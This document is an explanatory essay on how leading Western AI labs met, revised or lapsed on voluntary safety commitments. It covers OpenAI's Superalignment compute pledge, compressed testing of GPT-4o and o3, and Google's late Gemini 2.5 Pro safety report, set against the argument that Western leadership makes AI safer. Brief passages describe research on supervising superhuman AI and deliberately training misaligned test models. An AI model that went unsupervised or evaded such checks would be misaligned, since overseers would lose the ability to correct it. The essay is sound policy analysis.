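# Lapsed Safety Commitments at Western AI Labs and the Safer-Hands Claim

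## The safer-hands claim and the promises Western labs have made

The safer-hands claim is the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is less dangerous if Western companies, chiefly American ones, lead in building it. Its advocates have China in mind as the alternative, since no other country has well-funded laboratories close to the American level. The claim has helped shape American policy on chip exports, military uses of AI and regulation of the domestic AI industry.

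Critics of the safer-hands claim point to the labs' conduct. Since 2023 the leading Western developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, set limits in advance and hold back any model that crosses a limit without adequate safeguards. They met some of these promises late, rewrote others and left some unmet. How far this record counts against the claim depends on the wording of each promise, what the company did and which form of the claim is in dispute.

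Most of the promises cover only frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time. A company that trains such models is called a frontier developer or frontier lab.

### What the advocates argue

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the first country to have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would hold a military advantage like that of the American-led coalition over Iraq in the Gulf War, when a technological lead of 20 to 30 years decided the ground war in 100 hours. He wrote that a dictator with the same advantage could impose his will abroad and also make his rule permanent at home, because robotic soldiers and police would never refuse an order.

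Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would give a country time to address safety. He expected severe technical risks in the period when AI systems begin to build better AI systems, and he thought the leading country might then have to delay by six months or move much of its computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could do that, but fear of the rival would push a country only two months ahead to continue without caution. He had little hope for a treaty, since a few months' advantage might be decisive and each side would be tempted to abandon the agreement and race ahead. He also did not think American labs were trustworthy as they stood, because he believed their security was so weak that China could easily steal their methods.

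A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the theme for general readers in the Washington Post's *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024). The day before, in an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he had called for an American-led global coalition. His requests, some of which are excerpted in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, included stronger security at American AI firms, public-private partnerships to build computing infrastructure, and commercial diplomacy for AI. The stated purpose of the security measures was to keep the coalition ahead and let companies innovate. Such security is separate from testing whether a model is dangerous, and a company that is good at one can be poor at the other.

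In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a different argument for the claim. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended American limits on chip sales to China, which many people thought had failed because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model close to American performance at lower cost. Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, it could direct more talent and money to military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead. Keeping them from China would leave the United States and its allies as the only ones with the technology, at least for a time. This argument does not depend on how carefully any lab tests its models. Amodei described DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers but objected to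 the government they answer to.

In an interview with ChinaTalk the following month, he explained how an American lead could make AI safer. With a two-year lead, he said, American developers might spend six months making their own systems safe. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it.

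Anthropic made the clearest comparison of the labs themselves in *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper on two possible futures for the US-China contest. It argued that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for AI, and that a close race would pressure companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing. It also said that safety practice is weaker in Chinese labs than in American ones, citing among other figures that 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. It wanted the democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

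Amodei's other writing of 2026 is harder on his own industry. In January, after a passage on authoritarian governments, he called AI companies themselves the next tier of risk (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. It also called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release, because he doubted that AI could safely be entrusted fully to either companies or governments. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities, though he still held that declining to build the technology may simply hand it to authoritarian powers.

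### Three versions of the claim

People defend, or attack, at least three different propositions under this heading.

The absolute version of the safer-hands claim is that Western labs are safe enough to be left in charge of advanced AI. A broken promise is direct evidence against it, since the company itself had said it should take the precaution. A list of such lapses defeats this version fairly easily, but few prominent advocates hold it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both explicitly reject it, and officials who want fewer rules tend to argue that delay is the greater danger. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted the military to accept the risks of imperfect alignment (AI that does not reliably do what people intend) because he thought the risks of moving slowly were larger.

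The comparative version of the claim is that Western labs, whatever their faults, are safer than their rivals. Their broken promises count against this claim only when compared with the rivals' conduct. Simply counting broken promises can mislead, because a developer that promised nothing would look better than one that promised ten things and did eight.

The uniform version of the claim is that any Western lab will do. A promise that one lab kept and another broke is evidence against it, because it means the choice among Western labs matters too. Hardly anyone argues for this version openly, but people imply it when they speak of countries rather than companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives two examples. OpenAI, in comments to the Trump administration, contrasted American-led AI built on democratic principles with AI built by the Chinese Communist Party.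 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation but the United States set the global standard. Neither statement distinguishes a careful American company from a careless one. The two futures Amodei described in January 2025 don't either, since they differ only in whether China obtains the chips.

Broken promises weaken one argument for the claim more than another. In January 2025, Amodei preferred an American lead because of what the Chinese government would do with the technology, and a late safety report at an American company hardly affects that reason. Aschenbrenner's argument is more vulnerable because it rests on a forecast that a Western leader would slow down for safety once it had the time. Promises about testing and pausing offer small tests of that forecast. The tests are imperfect because the companies made their decisions under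 close competition, which Aschenbrenner said would destroy caution. But much of that competition comes from other American companies, and a national lead over China would not remove it.

Some objections to the claim don't depend on whether labs kept their promises. The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead lasts long enough to be useful. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They also think that talk of a race gives labs a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. Transformer describes how opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release, used the China argument in their lobbying. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but finds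 Amodei's account of what a Chinese lead would do "more asserted than demonstrated".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether to let the AI industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing that race. Most of the promises described below are written commitments by the labs to police themselves.

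### The companies and their joint promises

The seven developers that appear most often in the record of lapses have each published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. The names below follow the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models.

| Company | Description | Safety framework |
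|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT, under Sam Altman | Preparedness Framework (first version December 2023) |
| Anthropic | Maker of Claude; its founders left OpenAI, alarmed at the pace there | Responsible Scaling Policy (first version September 2023) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, maker of Gemini | Frontier Safety Framework (first version May 2024) |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook, known for its freely downloadable Llama models | Frontier AI Framework |
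| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, maker of Grok; SpaceXAI in some sources of 2026 | Risk Management Framework |
| Microsoft | Software company and large investor in OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud-computing company that also trains its own models | Frontier Model Safety Framework |

The first joint promises date from July 2023, when leading AI companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. There were eight, and the companies that met at Seoul a year later took them over almost word for word as practices they would continue:

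- testing by staff and outsiders who try to make a model do harm ("red-teaming"), with severe and novel threats in view
- work toward sharing information
- investment in security, including against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws
- ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from an AI
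- public reports on what a model can do, where it fails, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate
- priority for research on risks to society
- use of frontier AI on the world's greatest problems.

These promises differ a good deal in how easily a company can break them. Promises to "work toward", "invest in" or "prioritize" something set no amount or date, so a company that does a little has arguably kept them. The promise to publish reports is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report has been published. Developers usually keep it with a model card or system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests.

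The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), nine of the 16 signers were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, were added in February 2025. That brought the total to twenty signers, three of them Chinese. The text is useful as a common measure because companies on both sides of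 the safer-hands comparison accepted the same wording, which is rare.

The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signer promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, and several missed that deadline. Signers also promised to give the work enough resources, to be open about how they carry it out, and to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in checking it. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments are voluntary, and the text includes no penalty and no body to judge whether a company has complied.

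### How a safety framework works

The companies' frameworks share the logic in the first four paragraphs of the Seoul text. For example, suppose a developer is about to finish a model and worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The developer first tests for the ability. It might have biologists question the model, or it might give volunteers a planning task and compare those who have the model's help with those who do not. Signers at Seoul agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.

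The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The framework might set this threshold at the point where the model enables a person with ordinary training in biology to do work that otherwise takes a specialist. The developer has to set the threshold before it sees the result, because otherwise it can always choose a slightly higher one to avoid triggering the safeguards.

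If the model reaches the threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. Some restrict how the model can be used, such as filters that stop it from answering certain questions. Others protect against theft, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter.

The developer releases a model only after putting the safeguards in place and judging that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The Seoul signers committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. Several companies wrote a similar promise into their own frameworks. A pause pledge is a promise of this kind, to stop training or release until the required safeguards are ready.

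The developer in this example chose the threshold, ran the test and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the Seoul text, signers should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, and should take account of independent evaluations. But the decision to go ahead still depends on what the companies themselves "assess". A framework can therefore fail without outsiders noticing, because the developer can shorten the test, interpret the threshold in its own favour or accept a weak safeguard, and outsiders may have only its published report as evidence.

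### Lapse, breach and revision

Critics' lists mix quite different kinds of events, which three terms help to distinguish. A lapse is any safety promise that a company did not meet, met late, reinterpreted or withdrew. A breach is narrower and means conduct that contradicts the wording of a promise while the promise is in force. A revision is a change that a company openly makes to a promise.

A developer whose framework requires six weeks of testing breaches it by releasing a model after two. If the framework requires only "thorough" testing, employees who complain that two weeks was not thorough may well be describing a lapse, but whether there was a breach is open to argument. If the developer instead publishes a new version of the framework without the six-week rule, and releases the model the next day after two weeks of testing, it has withdrawn a promise without breaking one. In all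 three cases the model received the same two weeks of testing, and the people it might harm are equally exposed.

A breach casts doubt on a company's word, including its word on matters that outsiders cannot check. A company that revises a commitment may be perfectly honest, but the revision casts doubt on how long any promise of this sort will last once it becomes hard to keep. Anyone who expects a Western leader to slow down at the critical moment has reason to worry about both, and perhaps more about revision, because the critical moment is when the company would have the most to lose by pausing.

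The Seoul signers also expressly allowed themselves to revise their approaches, which "may evolve" provided that they publicly explain the changes and the reasons. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the undertaking not to release an unsafe model. There is a serious argument for allowing revision. Amodei reports that, in Anthropic's experience, a rigid list of requirements for future models tends to go wrong, because rules that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company that could never amend its framework would have to keep following guesses it made in 2023.

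The company that gains from a looser rule also decides whether to loosen it. When a company revises a rule, it therefore matters a good deal whether the change loosens or tightens it, when the change comes, and whether the company replaces what it removes. These questions matter most for pledges to pause, which some developers have since dropped.

For large developers, the difference between breaking a safety commitment and revising it now also matters legally. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may still revise its framework, but it risks breaking the law if it violates the version in force.

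## OpenAI's compute pledge and the one-week test of GPT-4o

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment and pledged a share of its compute (the chips and processing time that AI models need) to the problem the team would work on. None of the leading developers had yet published a safety framework, and SB 53 came into force two and a half years later. The promise resembles what Aschenbrenner expects of a leading Western lab, which he thinks may have to move much of its computing power to safety research at the critical moment. He knew the plan firsthand, since OpenAI credited him as a contributor to the announcement.

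OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after ten months. Earlier that month it had launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, after compressing its tests for catastrophic risks into one week.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control superintelligence. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote that they had no way to control such a system. The methods of the time relied on people to supervise a model, and people cannot reliably supervise something much cleverer than they are. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on a very large amount of compute, so it needed chips almost as much as it needed researchers. Along the way, it would use AI systems to help evaluate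 other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught the worst cases.

OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had already secured by July 2023. The summary at the top of the announcement has the same limit. OpenAI was to use the compute over the four years ending in July 2027.

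"Secured" is a vaguer word, because the announcement does not make clear whether it covers capacity that OpenAI had a right to but was not yet using. Much of OpenAI's computing power came from Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had invested $13 billion, $10 billion of it in 2023, and had provided custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI may therefore have had a good deal of unused capacity available to it by July 2023.

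OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team alone. It expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to applying them in products. But it described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT, so it could not easily count that existing work toward the 20%.

Many people took the promise to be larger than it was. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). The South China Morning Post reordered the words so that OpenAI seemed to be giving a fifth of the compute it had secured "over the next four years". Later press accounts often shortened the pledge to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI had promised less than that, and the size of the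 difference depends on how fast its supply of compute grew.

A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune's AI editor that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team that was supposed to receive the compute did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

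An example with invented numbers shows how much these readings differ. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to supply 100 units of compute a year, and that its total supply doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 200, 400 and 800. Over four years it would have 1,500 units.

| Reading of the pledge (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
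|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 supply in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 supply in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives alignment research 15 times as much compute as the two least generous ones. Growth in OpenAI's compute supply explains only part of the gap. If the supply had stayed at 100 units a year, the first two readings would both have come to 80 units. The last two would still have come to 20, because under them the pledge covers a fifth of one year's processing time rather than a fifth of the chips for as long as it lasts.

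The wording rules out the first reading. The second is perhaps the most natural, since a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years would normally leave them there the whole time. But on that reading, OpenAI can keep its word while the 20 units in the example fall from a fifth of its compute in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. A fixed amount of compute is a weak commitment from a company that expects to grow quickly, particularly when the research is supposed to matter most at the end of the period.

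### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said OpenAI's leaders divided compute among teams every quarter, and Superalignment's share was far below the promised level. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for additional chips, known as "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, conveyed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

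In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One of the sources said the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who was reinstated within days. Sutskever did not return to work afterward, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the team's allocation depended on bargaining inside the company, and the public promise did little to protect it.

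Leike confirmed part of this under his own name. He resigned the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members of the roughly 25-person team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company.

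Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in public. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also described an approach that put much more weight on testing the models then in development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. There is a reasonable case for that choice, because researchers can check a safety method on a model that exists, while work on superintelligence in 2023 had to proceed by analogy. But the July 2023 pledge was for work on superintelligence, and in the parts of their answer that Fortune reported, they neither accounted for the 20% nor said that OpenAI was withdrawing it, so the answer can't fairly be called a revision of the pledge.

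Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker investigation of Altman that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The reporters' names and the investigation's date come from Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Older chips do less work in the same time, so a count of chips would overstate what the team could do with them.

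A share of 1% to 2% is well below the 20%, 20% or 5% of the supply that the team would have received in the first year under the first three readings in the table. It fits only the last reading, in which almost all the compute arrives at the end. OpenAI could use that reading to defend itself, since the team existed for only ten months of the four-year period. But the defence is not very convincing, because a company that meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would presumably have told the people planning the research and kept a team to use it.

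Nobody has confirmed the figure on the record, and it may not be independent of Fortune's account, because the same people could have spoken to both publications. Members of a research team also have an interest in saying that it deserved more chips. Still, Kahn's sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's posts are consistent with it. The sources also had a financial reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

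Musk's lawsuit produced sworn evidence about the Superalignment team but did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge. Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned its founding charitable mission to enrich insiders and Microsoft. Sutskever testified that Superalignment had been doing "the most important work for the long term", but the Piedmont Exedra's report of his testimony includes no figure for the team's share of the chips. He was also asked about a document he had prepared for the board before Altman's dismissal, in which he accused Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks.) The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).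 The verdict does not show that OpenAI kept the pledge, because Musk's case was about the company's purpose and structure.

The pledge is a clear lapse. OpenAI attracted researchers with a promise of compute, gave their team a small part of it and closed the team within a year. Whether this was also a breach depends on how the pledge is read. If OpenAI promised the problem a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, it broke its word in the first year, unless other teams used the rest of that fifth on the same problem. If it promised only a total by July 2027, the deadline has not passed. In the invented example, OpenAI could still deliver all of the smallest version in the fourth year, using 2.5% of that year's compute. There is little sign that it intends to. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe),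 an OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. One remark doesn't establish what research OpenAI does, and Altman told the magazine that the company would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones.

The episode is awkward for the safer-hands claim mainly because OpenAI had promised fairly little. It offered a fifth of a fixed supply of computing power while warning that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even lead to human extinction. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a leading developer to give up much more, when each month of computing time would be worth far more to it. A two-year lead over China might make that sacrifice easier, but it would not by itself change how a company divides its chips. In 2023 and 2024, the team's requests competed with OpenAI's own products and other research.

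### One week for GPT-4o

Altman and Brockman preferred careful testing of each new model. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, had just become the first major model to go through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was then five months old. The framework dealt with catastrophic risks, which the company defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Under its rules, a dedicated team runs the tests and records the results on a scorecard. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the scorecard and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

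In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post attributed this to three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

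A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on OpenAI's behalf, gave part of the company's account. He agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the schedule had been "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had known in April that time would be short. It had rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could begin as soon as the model was ready. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

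The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. Because OpenAI had an earlier version ready, it could expect to launch something on the chosen date whatever the new tests revealed. Employees also expected the model to pass, and companies usually plan celebrations in advance. But the plan protected the public only if the testers could recognize an alarming result within the week and the company's leaders were willing to act on it at once. The Safety Advisory Group, which was supposed to help them decide, had been warned that it would have little time to study the results.

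OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had tested the model extensively, with internal and external testers, to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some audio and visual features at first so that safety work could continue. The member of the preparedness team also denied that his colleagues had skimped on the tests, but said that the team was rethinking its whole method and that afterwards they had told each other not to do it this way again.

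The evidence for the single week is good, since employees who criticized the process and a representative who defended it gave the same figure. They disagreed about whether a week was enough, which outsiders can't easily judge. The three critics spoke anonymously, for fear of retaliation. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February 2024, made a similar complaint under his own name. He said in a podcast interview that he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. His complaint supports the idea that the problem was wider than one launch, but he left before the GPT-4o tests.

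The complaint in the Post's report was about the testing procedure, and nobody quoted there claimed that GPT-4o was dangerous. When a company rushes a test of a harmless model, no harm results that time, but the company learns little about whether the procedure would catch a harmful one, and its staff see that the launch date takes priority over testing.

The one-week test would be a breach only if OpenAI had made a promise that ruled it out. The White House commitments on testing set no minimum time. According to the Post, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to use outside auditors and human evaluators, including people with doctorates and training in biology, if the risks were high enough. The Post mentioned no minimum number of days, and nobody it quoted accused OpenAI of breaking such a rule. The employee who said that they had failed at the process came closest, but did not identify,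 in the published remark, a step that the team left out.

On this evidence, the GPT-4o test was a lapse in the broad sense but probably not a breach. OpenAI had presented its framework as a new standard of rigour, and the people who applied it admitted that they did not want to repeat the way they had done so. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, raised a more general objection, telling the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully or support them with credible methods. The details of the GPT-4o test became public only because employees talked to reporters, and OpenAI then confirmed how long the test had lasted.

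The Seoul commitments were announced on 21 May 2024, eight days after GPT-4o's launch, so OpenAI had not yet signed them when it tested the model. OpenAI's promise at Seoul to give safety work enough resources came on the same day that Fortune published its account of the chips Superalignment never received.

### Months for GPT-4, days for o3

In July 2024, Held also promised that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future, but she did not say how much. Nine months later, new accounts suggested that OpenAI was allowing less time.

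These accounts first appeared in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April. Eight people, either OpenAI employees or outside testers, said they had been given "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The model was o3, a successor to the reasoning model o1. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. People involved in the later tests also complained that the work was less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

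According to Windows Central, a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months, long after a test of a few days would have ended. Some abilities appear only when a tester tries an unusual approach, combines the model with other tools, or learns from many failed attempts how to phrase a request, and this kind of exploration is hard to speed up.

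The comparison with GPT-4 has limits, though. Testers in 2025 knew from earlier models which abilities to look for, and a company can prepare its questions in advance or run many of them automatically, so work that first took two months may take much less time for later models. But preparation helps least with abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which are a large part of the reason for testing a more powerful model at length.

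It is also unclear what the "days" measure. An outside tester may receive the model for three days while OpenAI's own staff have been testing earlier versions for weeks. With GPT-4o, the preparedness team had already tested an earlier version before the final week. If the six months for GPT-4 covered the whole period before release and the days for o3 covered only one group's access to a late version, the real reduction was smaller than the difference between the two figures. Access to a late version is still important, because changes made near the end of training can give a model new abilities that a test of an earlier version would miss.

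The evidence for o3 is weaker in one respect than the evidence for GPT-4o. A company representative confirmed the single week of testing for GPT-4o, while the sources for o3 were all unnamed and gave an imprecise figure. There were more of them, though, and some may have worked outside OpenAI. If their accounts are right, OpenAI did not keep Held's promise of more time, at least for the people who complained. Because she named no amount of time and no model, a breach would again be almost impossible to prove.

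The sources also said that OpenAI was hurrying its releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder. All three are American, so a larger lead over China would have given the people testing o3 little extra time.

OpenAI could settle most of these questions by publishing a log for each model that shows when each group of testers received it, which version they received, and when the Safety Advisory Group saw the results. None of the accounts of GPT-4o or o3 cites such a log. Their figures also end in April 2025. OpenAI has since revised its Preparedness Framework, and test periods of a week in 2024 and a few days in 2025 don't show how long it tests its 2026 models.

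## Safety reports published late or not at all

During 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released products without a safety report. The dates of release and publication are public, whereas the disputes over how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o3 depended on what employees told reporters. The most prominent complaint concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise. Few people dispute the dates in that case, but it is difficult to say which promise, if any, Google broke.

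### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release "experimental". It published no report on its safety tests that day, although it claimed that the model beat its rivals on standard benchmarks by "meaningful margins". When Fortune asked about the missing report, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model internally before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published one. They had also asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British and American governments' testing institutes, but the spokesperson did not address the question. The British institute, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had evaluated earlier generations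 of Gemini.

The first report, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Much of it dealt with performance in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The safety results were mainly five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, the new model's rate of breaking Google's content rules in text was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google named excessive refusals and a "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. It said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework but gave no results, and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card did not mention outside testers.

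Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He thought its gaps suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests before releasing the model, and perhaps still had not (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He also considered a less alarming explanation, that Google had finished the tests but now had a policy of withholding results until it released a model to all its users. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family".

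On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added that "third-party external testers" had taken part, without naming them, according to TIME. A further version, dated 9 May, gives the results and also covers an updated model. Google found that the March model had reached none of its critical capability levels, the company's name for capability thresholds. But the model had reached an "alert threshold" for cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the real threshold as an early warning. To reach the real threshold, a model would have to cut the cost of a serious attack to a tenth or less. The March model had solved 4 of 12 hacking challenges set at an experienced professional's level. Google said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

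These results are fairly reassuring about the model, and none of Google's critics claimed that the missing report had led to harm. The publication date still matters, because people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than a month before they could learn that it had reached one of Google's own alert thresholds.

According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google published a longer report in late June. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, said the report still did not name the outside testers or indicate whether they included any government.

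The group's British branch, PauseAI UK, organized the parliamentarians' letter and released it on 29 August. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner, and their number later rose to 63. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, asks the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. It also asks for a timetable for future safety reports and, for each model, the names of the governments and outside organizations that tested it and the dates of their tests.

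Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company now named three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The spokesperson's statement may well be literally accurate, but someone who read only that statement would probably assume that UK AISI tested the model before its release.

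### The charge against the wording

Press accounts of the letter emphasized the promise to "publicly report" what a model can do and where it fails. Google's critics can't rely much on that promise, because the Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, sets no date for it. A company that reports three weeks after releasing a model has still reported. The signers did not write that the report should come out with the model, though many readers would assume so because a warning is most useful to people who have not yet started using the product.

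PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* cited two other passages, arguing that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders are involved.

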